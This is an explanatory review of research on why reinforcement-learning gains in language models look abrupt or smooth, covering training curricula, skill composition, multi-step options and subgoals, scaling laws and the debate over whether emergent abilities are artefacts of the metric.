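The researchers then trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, to multiply whole numbers, and rewarded only exactly correct products. When trained on numbers of a single length, the smaller model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero on five-digit numbers for all 1,000 steps. The larger model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers separately, and the skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits.

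When trained on a mix of every length from three to nine digits, the smaller model learned the lengths in order, each shortly after the one before, and even solved some nine-digit problems. With only three, six and nine digits in the mix, it plateaued for a long time before learning six digits and never learned nine. Lack of practice can't explain this failure, because nine-digit problems made up a third of this mix and only a seventh of the first. The larger model showed the same pattern. It learned ten-digit multiplication soon after six-digit when the mix included both, but only after a long plateau when the next-longest problems had four digits.

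The training mix therefore helps determine whether a gain looks abrupt. In the theory, the rise from 1% to 99% at a given length is fast with either kind of mix, but the plateau before it lasts longer with one than the other. When the mix contains closely spaced lengths, the model is nearly always improving at one of them, so its average score climbs steadily. When the gaps between lengths are large, the average stays flat and then jumps. The same model could produce either curve, so someone who knew the model and the task but not the training data could not tell which to expect.

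Developers have a reason to fill the gaps, since a stalled run wastes computing power. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes one method, which samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. It then adds a little guidance from a teacher to a few of them, so that some attempts succeed and ordinary reinforcement learning can take over. If such methods become standard, gains from reinforcement learning should tend to be smoother.

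Huang and colleagues varied only the length of the problems. Hard problems in real training may also need rare knowledge or a different kind of reasoning, and it is less clear what a smooth progression from easy to hard would look like for them. DELTA's two intermediate problem families were about equally difficult, yet only one helped the model learn harder problems.

### New skills or rare ones made common

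Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or only makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally. The usual test is to compare the original and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the original model matches the trained one when both get enough attempts, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable.

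*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the best-known case for amplification. In its experiments, trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up or overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in the original models. Training also left the models unable to solve some problems that the original models could solve.

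Whether an ability looks absent or already present in a pass@k test depends heavily on k. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, but an even chance in 727,000. Language models give nearly every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so a "new" ability can only mean one that was out of reach within a realistic number of attempts. By that definition, DELTA's Manufactoria skill was new to the model.

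#### Combining primitive skills

Experiments on combining skills give clearer evidence, because researchers can control which primitive skills a model has learned and whether it has seen them together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning on single functions then improved the model's use of them but did not teach it to apply one function to the output of another. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations did teach this, and the skill extended to more complex combinations. It also transferred to a different task, provided that the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither the extension nor the transfer. Yuan and colleagues argue that the evidence for amplification comes mainly from tasks on which the original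 model already did well when given many attempts, so a new skill could improve the results only slightly.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) obtained both outcomes in one study, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They invented biographies and asked questions that required a model to combine facts it had memorised with facts in the prompt. A model that learned the combined task directly from worked examples correctly answered 90% of questions of familiar types, but only 18% of questions about relationships its training questions had never covered. Reinforcement learning barely improved this model, and with 32 attempts the version without it did equally well.

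Another model first learned the two skills separately. It then answered 24% to 35% of the questions that combined them, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled those scores, and the model still outperformed the version without it even when both had 512 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the skills gained much less from reinforcement learning.

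*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found stricter limits using arithmetic puzzles that a model could solve by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited about half the puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model that knew both methods from 47% to 96%, mainly by teaching it which one to use on each puzzle. That change took about 40 training steps, so a score can rise sharply without the model learning a new method. A model that knew only the forward method improved from 57% to 58%.

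The same team then gave models chains of three to five puzzles in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on these chains if the earlier training had included chains of two, but no improvement if it had included only single puzzles, even though the model had all the primitive skills.

This result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, but the difference may come from how far each model had to go beyond what it could already do. Yuan and colleagues' model practised simple combinations, and Cheng and colleagues' model already answered at least about a quarter of the combined questions when reinforcement learning began. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model went straight from single puzzles to chains of at least three. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, likewise found that models with every primitive skill can fail to improve if they never produce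 a complete solution during training.

Other experiments suggest that practice at combining skills helps models more than further practice on each skill. In *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning but seldom solved problems that required two of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Practice on single operations barely improved performance on long sequences, whereas practice on sequences improved performance on both.

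He et al. give two reasons. First, errors accumulate, so a model that is 98% accurate at each operation completes only 55% of 30-step sequences. Second, sequences lead to situations that seldom occur when a model is trained on one operation at a time.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to larger models by joining existing training problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second. The table gives the models' average accuracy on chains of three problems, which neither kind of training included.

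| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The models that practised single problems still solved 40% to 70% of the chains, so the result is evidence that practice improves the ability to combine skills, not that the ability was missing before.

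Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested for a missing combination more directly, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They removed from the training set every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or an extension of it. The original model could write expressions of this form but hardly ever did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts. After training on the remaining puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used the missing form correctly. The models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers, but within 32 attempts they also solved about 70% of puzzles with five numbers and over 40% of those with six.

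The models learned balanced expressions, which split the numbers into two equal groups, before lopsided ones. The hardest were expressions such as A/(B − C/D), in which the model has to choose division before it has computed the divisor.

#### Watching the steps become shorter

Most of these experiments measure only whether the final answer is right. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could also check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time, and then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter. On the harder problems, writing out the solution one rule at a time took more space than the model had, so it needed shortcuts.

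With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which in planning is called a macro. By the end of training, most of the macros it used were ones it had used before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits and applied them to a type of problem that had not required them in training.

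A comparison with simpler training suggests why reinforcement learning worked. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the small model only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also copied the invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures.

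This is direct evidence that a learned system can build reusable parts that make harder problems solvable. But the parts emerged gradually. Macros began to spread around training step 5,000 and overtook single rules only around step 12,500. The model kept finding new macros throughout, and its success rate rose gradually.

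## Exploring with learned multi-step actions

The small model that learned to combine rewriting rules found each macro by trial and error while writing its solutions piece by piece. A learner that already has suitable multi-step actions can explore by trying those instead. In modern learned systems, exploring this way is the closest counterpart to planning with macros.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such an action an option. It has three parts:

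- a start condition, which is the set of situations in which the agent can choose the option
- a way of acting, or policy, which picks each basic action according to the current situation
- a stop condition, which gives the chance that the option ends in each situation.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door, which is available only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. A fixed macro would repeat the same arm movements wherever the knob was. A macro is an option whose actions never vary, and a single action is an option that lasts one step. Because options include single actions, a learner can choose among options with the methods it already uses for actions.

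In the earlier 20-step example, reliable four-step options raise the success rate from one in a million to one in 32, if the learner picks the right one half the time. If each option also failed 10% of the time, the rate would drop only to about one in 54. A long list of options lowers the rate more. If it cut the chance of a right choice to one in 16, the rate would return to one in a million, because 16^5 equals 2^20.

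Getting a system to learn useful options has proved difficult. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common failures. Either one option takes over all of the system's behaviour, or the system switches options at every step. In both cases the system gets no benefit from being able to use multi-step actions.

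### Subgoals inside a next-action predictor

In the Google study *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues avoided these failures by looking for options inside a model trained only to predict.

The experiments used two small worlds. In the first, a 7 × 7 grid with four walls, an agent must step on coloured cells in a set order. The attempt ends if the agent steps on a wrong colour or after 100 moves. The eight colours form four fixed pairs, and each pair is one subgoal. The demonstrations cover 16 tasks of three pairs each. The test task has six pairs, and none of its transitions between pairs appears in the demonstrations.

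The second world replaces the agent with a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which must control eight joints to move. This world has four colours, each of which is a subgoal, and allows up to 500 steps. In both worlds, the agent is rewarded only for completing the whole sequence.

The researchers first trained a base model to predict each next action in the demonstrations, and to some extent the next observation. The data contained no rewards or subgoal labels. The model still learned to represent the subgoals, presumably because knowing where an agent is heading makes its next move easier to predict. In the grid world, a simple classifier using the activity in the model's middle layers identified the current subgoal about 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A perfect score is impossible because the first moves towards red may also be the first moves towards green. The classifier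 became more confident as the agent made more moves.

To test whether the subgoals could also control behaviour, the researchers used labels to train a small adjustment to the model's internal activity for each subgoal. Switching on an adjustment made the model head for that subgoal. Switching them on in the right order let the model solve the new, longer tasks at a high rate without retraining.

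The next stage used no labels. A second network, the metacontroller, learned to produce the adjustments while the base model's weights stayed frozen. At each step, a gate either kept the current adjustment or replaced it with a new one. Training rewarded accurate predictions of the demonstrator's actions and penalised the information in each new adjustment, with no penalty for keeping the old one. During training, the metacontroller received the whole demonstration, including future steps, because an agent's destination often becomes clear only later.

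The gate learned to stay almost fully closed except when the demonstrator changed subgoals, although the data did not mark those moments. The result is close to a set of options. The adjustment supplies the way of acting and the gate supplies the stop condition. There is no start condition, so the agent can choose any subgoal anywhere.

### Reinforcement learning over subgoals

Finally, the researchers replaced the part of the metacontroller that used information from the future with a policy that used only the past. They trained this policy with reinforcement learning to choose an adjustment each time the gate opened, and kept everything else fixed. They call the method internal reinforcement learning. In the grid world, six good choices of subgoal can replace dozens of single moves.

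Ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the task. A million episodes would therefore contain about one success, and the method learned nothing from them. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both worlds, while the ordinary method and three other alternatives all failed within a million episodes. (The ant's scores are relative to the expert that produced the demonstrations, which itself completed only 70% of the test tasks.)

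One of the alternatives helps to explain the success. The researchers held the gate open, so the metacontroller chose a new adjustment at every step. This version had the same extra training as the full method and began with a high success rate, but it failed to improve. When dozens of choices come before a single reward, the learner can't easily tell which ones led to it. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed a simplified case with one subgoal, where the noise in the learning signal grows with the number of moves if the method credits individual moves, but not if it credits the choice of subgoal. Multi-step actions therefore helped the agent to find successes and learn from them.

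In the other alternative, the base model's weights kept changing while the metacontroller learned. The two networks usually settled on one adjustment at the start of each sequence and kept it, and the success rate stayed close to zero. An older method called CompILE, which looks for subgoals directly in demonstrations, did no better. The useful subgoals came from the earlier training on next actions. Sampling the base model's actions would have shown almost no ability to do the task, although the model already had most of the necessary parts.

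The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The researchers built both worlds out of subgoals, used demonstrations of agents pursuing those subgoals, and tested new arrangements of the same subgoals. They caution that the setting is controlled and that the method has yet to be tried on larger models and tasks. The base model learned the subgoals even when the demonstrations included random moves, but the metacontroller extracted them less well as the demonstrations got noisier.

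The learned subgoals were also imprecise on their own. In one test with the ant, switching on a "go to blue" adjustment partway through a run raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never occurred in that order in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. Reinforcement learning had to find better adjustments than these before the ant could complete four colours in a row.

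### When multi-step actions don't help

In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) point out that most of the field's major successes by then did not use multi-step actions, including superhuman play on Atari games and the discovery of faster ways to multiply matrices. They show that in tasks where every action has a predictable effect and the only reward is for reaching the goal, the benefit of multi-step actions depends on how much the solutions to different starting positions have in common. They measure this with an incompressibility score. A score near 0 means a few patterns account for most solutions, and a score near 1 means the solutions look almost like random sequences.

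For a learner that already has enough experience to learn from, they define the difficulty of a task as the number of available actions times the average length of the shortest solution. Macros reduce the second number but increase the first. Let A be the number of basic actions and B the number after adding macros. For puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, where no sequence of actions solves two different positions,

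new difficulty ÷ old difficulty ≥ (B × log A) ÷ (A × log B) × incompressibility.

The 2 × 2 × 2 cube in their experiments has three basic twists and a score of 0.81. By this formula, one macro can make learning at most 15% easier, and three macros at most 1% easier. Ten macros would make it at least about 50% harder, however well they were chosen. LEMMA, a program that can propose macros or find none worthwhile, proposed none for this cube.

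Korf's success with 238 macros on the full cube is consistent with this, because his program never had to learn which macro to use. Its table selected one according to the position of the next piece. The table amounts to a single skill, "put the next piece in place", whose actions depend on the situation. With that skill, nearly every position has the same short solution, which is to use the skill repeatedly. Li and colleagues show that skills of this kind can make solutions more alike, whereas different solutions stay different with fixed macros. An option's main advantage over a macro is thus that it can respond to the situation.

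Finding a first success is a separate problem. Extra actions don't automatically make it harder, and they help if they make lucky attempts more likely. Li and colleagues prove that in some tasks the right skills make success easier to find but harder to learn from. Multi-step actions can also make the first success harder to find. If nearly every sequence of actions solves some position, and positions come up about as often as random sequences solve them, random exploration is already well spread across the solutions. Adding any multi-step action will favour some solutions at the expense of the rest.

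They tested the theory with options that an existing algorithm, LOVE, had learned. The table compares how much practice each task required with and without these options.

| Task | Incompressibility | Practice needed with options, as a fraction of practice without |
|---|---|---|
| Walking around a cliff | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Collecting two objects in a grid world | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| Eight Puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 |
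| 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the cliff walk always starts from the same square and one macro can contain the entire solution. The last two figures are uncertain by almost 0.2 either way. They probably also overstate how much the options help, because the researchers recorded a 1 whenever options made learning slower. Even so, the difference between the grid world and the puzzles is enormous. A 4,000-fold saving can make a hopeless task feasible, whereas a saving of a third would hardly show on a graph of progress.

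Kobayashi and colleagues' grid world closely resembles the object-collecting task, so this theory would predict a very large gain. The two studies differ on one point. Li and colleagues conclude that skills help more with exploration than with learning from experience, but in Kobayashi and colleagues' study, the version of the metacontroller with its gate held open explored well and failed at learning. The studies measured different things. Li and colleagues' measure reflects how many combinations of situation and action a learner has to cover, but it leaves out the problem of dividing the credit for one reward among many earlier choices. That problem is severe when a language model earns a reward only for a finished answer.

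### Comments as actions in computer code

Language models need options for tasks that nobody designed around clear subgoals. In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models such options during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which a model continues to learn from expert data.

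In their theory, mid-training rules out useless actions and speeds up the reinforcement learning that follows. The number of demonstrations needed to rule out useless actions grows with the size of the smallest set of actions that is good enough for every task, so a small set of widely useful skills requires fewer demonstrations. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly less than 1, for each step of delay. When actions last k steps, the upper limit on the number of rounds of learning is proportional to 1/(1 − γ^k). If γ is 0.99, this expression falls from 100 for single-step actions to about 25 for four-step actions.

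That fourfold saving is much smaller than the change from one in a million to one in 32. The theorem assumes a learner that can already evaluate its current policy, so it leaves out the wait for a first success. In both results, multi-step actions help only if a small set of them covers every task. Zhang and colleagues give examples that make this plausible but don't prove it for language or code.

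The RA3 method treats each line of a Python program as a basic action. Before each line of human-written code, the model either writes a short comment or moves on without one. Reinforcement learning rewards comments that make the next few lines easier to predict and subtracts a small penalty for each comment. A comment is therefore worth writing only when it marks a change of intention, such as the start of a search through a network of connected points. The model then trains on the code with these comments included.

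The table gives the average score on four programming tests, with one attempt at each problem.

| Model | Before mid-training | After ordinary next-token training | After RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 23.3% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 37.9% | 41.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% |

Both methods used the same billion tokens of code, although RA3 needed extra computation to produce the comments. Its lead over ordinary training was four to five points for the two small models but only about one point for the largest. The comments may help larger models less because those models can already infer what a programmer is trying to do, much as LILO's language model gained little from a library function for vowels. When the researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on programming problems, those trained with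 RA3 learned faster and ended with higher scores.

The length of the actions mattered here too. When the penalty was too small, the model wrote a comment before nearly every line and did no better than with ordinary training. It wrote no comments when the penalty was too large. With the best setting, it commented on fewer than 40% of lines. The improvements were useful, but at a few percentage points on a programming test, they were far smaller than the change in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment.

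### Agents that keep or replace a subgoal

Some language-model agents write their subgoals in words. *HiPER* (2026) describes an agent that decides at each turn whether to keep its current subgoal or write a new one, and then chooses an action. During training, the agent gets separate credit for planning and for carrying out the plan.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that this agent often fails in one of the old ways. By the end of training, it spent more than half of its turns replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. At other times it kept a subgoal for too long. Their method, STAC, adds a small penalty for each mistake and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. With STAC, the average subgoal lasted 4.0 turns on household tasks and 2.9 turns on a simulated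 shopping site.

The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The Qwen model has 0.6 billion parameters and the Llama model has 1 billion. GRPO and GiGPO train agents without subgoals, and GiGPO also assigns credit to individual steps.

| Method | Household, Qwen | Shopping, Qwen | Household, Llama | Shopping, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.9% | 44.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
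| GiGPO | 59.1% | 51.3% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| HiPER | 81.5% | 56.5% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| STAC | 89.3% | 67.5% | 40.4% | 15.3% |

On household tasks with Qwen, HiPER beat GiGPO by 22 points even though most of its subgoals were short-lived. Much of that advantage must therefore come from something other than multi-step actions, perhaps from simply writing down a plan or from how the training assigns credit. STAC scored eight points higher than HiPER, but with so few runs that difference could be due to chance. One of the HiPER runs also ended with output that the system could almost never parse, which would have lowered HiPER's average.

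The results on the shopping task with Llama look more like the stalls that sparse rewards produce. The untrained model succeeded in 0.3% of attempts, and three of the four methods finished with a success rate of zero. Only the agent with longer-lasting subgoals made progress, and after 150 rounds of training it still failed about 85% of the time.

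## Why jumps can hide in smooth curves and smooth gains can look like jumps

The small model that learned to combine rewriting rules improved gradually as it collected macros. The network that learned modular addition also built its circuit gradually, but its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The shape of a performance curve is therefore weak evidence about what changed inside a model. Many sudden gains can average out to a smooth curve, and steady improvement can look like a jump if the metric counts only complete success.

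### Many small steps in one smooth curve

The average prediction error of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly following a power law: each tenfold increase in size cuts the error by about the same fraction. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this curve is the sum of many sudden steps. They make three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network either has one or lacks it.
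2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which the data call for each skill follows a power law. The skill ranked k comes up in proportion to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

Suppose α is 1, every prediction needs exactly one skill, and a network predicts correctly whenever it has that skill. The most common skill then covers 61% of predictions, the second 15% and the third 7%.

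| Skills learned | Remaining error | Share of that error removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

The remaining error is the total frequency of the skills the network still lacks. After the network has learned n skills, the error is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so here learning ten times as many skills cuts the error to about a tenth. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a network ten times as large has room for ten times as many skills, and the error falls with size according to the same power law. Real language models improve much more slowly. Across the six smallest Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues tested, the exponent was 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cut the error by about 17%.

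In the example, the 101st skill comes up in about one prediction in 17,000. Learning it would take the network from complete failure to complete success on a test of that skill alone, but would lower its average error only from 0.605% to 0.599%.

The average error would fall suddenly if a common skill were also hard to learn. If the network acquired the most common skill only after the next hundred, its error would drop from 61% to 0.6% in one step. A smooth trend is therefore evidence against a late discovery that improves predictions on most of the data at once, but not against sudden gains in particular abilities.

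Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of the sparse-parity problem, in which each answer depends on three bits out of 100. The versions' frequencies in the training data followed a power law. Networks learned each version abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, but the total error fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is less clear. For some words in a text, the error drops at one model size, but for most it falls at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the words in this second group draws on several skills. That may be right, but any gradual curve can be divided into smaller steps, so these curves don't count as evidence for the theory.

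### The power law of practice

Psychologists faced the same puzzle decades earlier. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that the time people need for a task falls as a power of practice, in activities as different as reading inverted text and rolling cigars. They explained this smooth improvement by chunking, in which a learner stores a recurring pattern and then handles it as one unit, much as a planner stores a macro.

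In one task, people looked at ten lights and pressed the keys that matched the ones that were on. Any two lights have only four patterns, so each pattern returns about every four trials. All ten lights together have 1,023 patterns, so each returns about once in a thousand trials. People therefore learn small chunks quickly. Larger chunks save more time but come up far less often, so improvement slows down.

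In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort found that averaging over people had helped produce the power-law shape, and that exponential curves usually fitted individuals better. In 2017, Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt described plateaus, dips and leaps in individual records and linked the leaps to the discovery of new methods. A new method can speed up nearly every trial at once, whereas a chunk speeds up only the trials that contain its pattern. Learning by chunks can therefore look smooth even in one person's record, while a change of method is more likely to appear as a jump.

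### Breakthroughs beneath a smooth loss

Researchers can look for sudden drops hidden in a network's average error by splitting that average into parts. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small parity tasks that appeared with different frequencies. The error on each task collapsed at a different time, so the fall in the average lasted 22.6 times as long as the fall on a typical task.

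In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a part of its own with a part shared with other tasks. On the task the researchers highlight, the error fell in two steps. When the network had learned only the task's own part, it could determine the answer in half the cases and had to guess in the rest. The error stayed at that level until the network learned the shared part, then dropped to almost zero. A task that needs several parts can thus improve in several steps even if the network learns each part suddenly, and with enough parts the steps would look like a smooth curve.

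Minniti and colleagues also revise the rule that networks learn common skills first. In their theory, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often the skill comes up. Calculating x^8, for instance, is much easier for a network that can already square a number, because it can square three times. Networks learned simple tasks first when the composite tasks containing them came up only slightly more often. But when composite tasks came up five times as often, networks learned most of those first, apparently by a direct shortcut instead of by reusing simpler skills.

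Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that doesn't require a list of skills in advance. It works in three stages:

1. Choose a set of directions in which the network's weights can move, favouring those in which the error is most sensitive to movement.
2. For each word or digit the network predicts, estimate how much of the change in error came from movement in each direction.
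3. Group the predictions whose errors changed at the same time in the same direction, and look for what they have in common.

In a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the digits by their ordinary error curves separated the hundreds from the tens and so on, but did not pick out the digits that required carrying a 1. In the best such group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% using the new method. After step 1,000, when the overall error had levelled off, about a third of the new groups still showed a breakthrough, while none of the ordinary groups did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the new method found groups that matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

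These breakthroughs are sudden only along one direction in the weights. The full error on the same predictions often fell smoothly, so a test of the model's answers would not have shown a jump. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

### Sharp learning without a discovery

A skill can rise suddenly without the discovery of a new part. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute such rises to layers of a network speeding up each other's learning. Suppose a skill's strength is the product of two weights, a and b, in successive layers, and full strength is 1. Training then changes a at the rate b × (1 − ab), and b at the rate a × (1 − ab). Both weights grow slowly while they are small, but as each grows, the other grows faster.

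If both weights start at 0.01, the skill takes 3.5 units of time to reach 10% of its full strength and only another 2.2 to reach 90%. If they start at 0.001, the first stage takes 5.8 units and the second still takes 2.2. If the skill depended on a single weight instead of the product of two, it would improve fastest at the start, with no plateau.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used equations of this kind to predict when a small neural network would learn each of five parity tasks. They fitted one constant to a single task, and the equations then closely matched the sudden rise of the other four. The equations start with every skill already built in and only adjust its strength, so the constant, which slows learning 22-fold, stands for the time a real network spends finding the bits each task depends on. Ordinary training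 of a network with several layers should therefore produce an S-shaped curve whether or not the skill is an abstraction that other tasks can use.

### When steady improvement looks like a jump

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 60% of attempts.

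| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right out of 50, on average | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 77% | 8% |
| 97% | 48.5 | 86% | 22% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 95% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 99.5% | 95% |

Someone who counted correct steps would report a small rise, from 45 to 49.5. The model can make this gain by making fewer mistakes, without learning a new method.

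*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this effect accounts for many reported emergent abilities. It starts from a per-token error that falls smoothly with model size, so the chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly. If all L tokens in an answer must be right, accuracy is about p^L. The paper also attributes apparent jumps to small test sets. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, which would make it look completely unable to do the task.

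They tested three predictions on models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition:

- With partial credit, the gain should become gradual. It did when they counted the tokens that would have to change to correct each answer.
- With enough test questions, even small models should score above chance. They did.
- As answers get longer, accuracy should fall geometrically. It did, at least approximately.

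Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had identified there were measured with one of two scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option above the rest. When the researchers rescored the answers of LaMDA, a family of Google models, using the probability given to each option, the jumps disappeared. They also made a steadily improving image classifier seem to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only for sets of images with no mistakes.

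*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* concludes only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities. All-or-nothing scoring is still valid, since a program with one faulty line may not run at all, and a user who needs 50 correct steps gains little from 45. But the paper attributes the jump to the way this scoring registers smooth gains in the reliability of each step, so anyone who measured that reliability could have calculated when the whole task would become feasible.

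### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti and colleagues criticize two of Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements. They object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also question the score used to detect emergence automatically in the BIG-Bench analysis. It divides the full range of results by the typical difference in results between one model size and the next, and only scores above 100 count as emergence. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score 8.5, despite the large last step. The second objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which rests on abilities that Wei picked out by hand.

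Other critics point to abilities that jump even when the score allows partial credit. Wei and colleagues listed several, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. The translation example is weaker than it looks, because a score that allows partial credit can still have a threshold. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BLEU can give zero when no four-word run matches, even if every shorter run does.

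Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the metric argument by tracking models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 tests during training. On eight tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size scored no better than chance until their average prediction error fell to about 2.2. On the exam questions, the same turning point appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

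A third measure, the Brier score, fell even before the turning point. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so it can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues' results are good evidence that some abilities have a delayed start, but weaker evidence of sharp gains, because performance climbed gradually after the turning point.

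Clearer cases of abrupt change come from tracking what happens inside a model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Angelica Chen and colleagues studied the attention structure that follows a sentence's grammar. It emerged abruptly whether they measured how often the model attended most to the grammatically correct word, which involves a threshold, or how much attention it gave that word, which doesn't. The model's grammar improved abruptly too, even when they compared the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Gu and colleagues' thresholds for memorising biographies also remain when they measure prediction error instead of correct answers.

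*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same point in training. A single badly chosen score can't easily explain this, though a change in word length is very different from gaining a new ability.

Even a continuous measure can make a steady change look sharp. Suppose the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives the right answer rises steadily from −10 to 0. For the first half of that rise, the probability stays below 1%. It reaches 14% at −2 and 37% at −1, then climbs to 100%. Prediction error, the negative of this logarithm, falls steadily throughout. A jump that appears in probability but not in prediction error may therefore be another effect of the scale.

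### Chance differences between training runs

Most graphs of ability against model size show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well, others almost always failed, and few fell in between.

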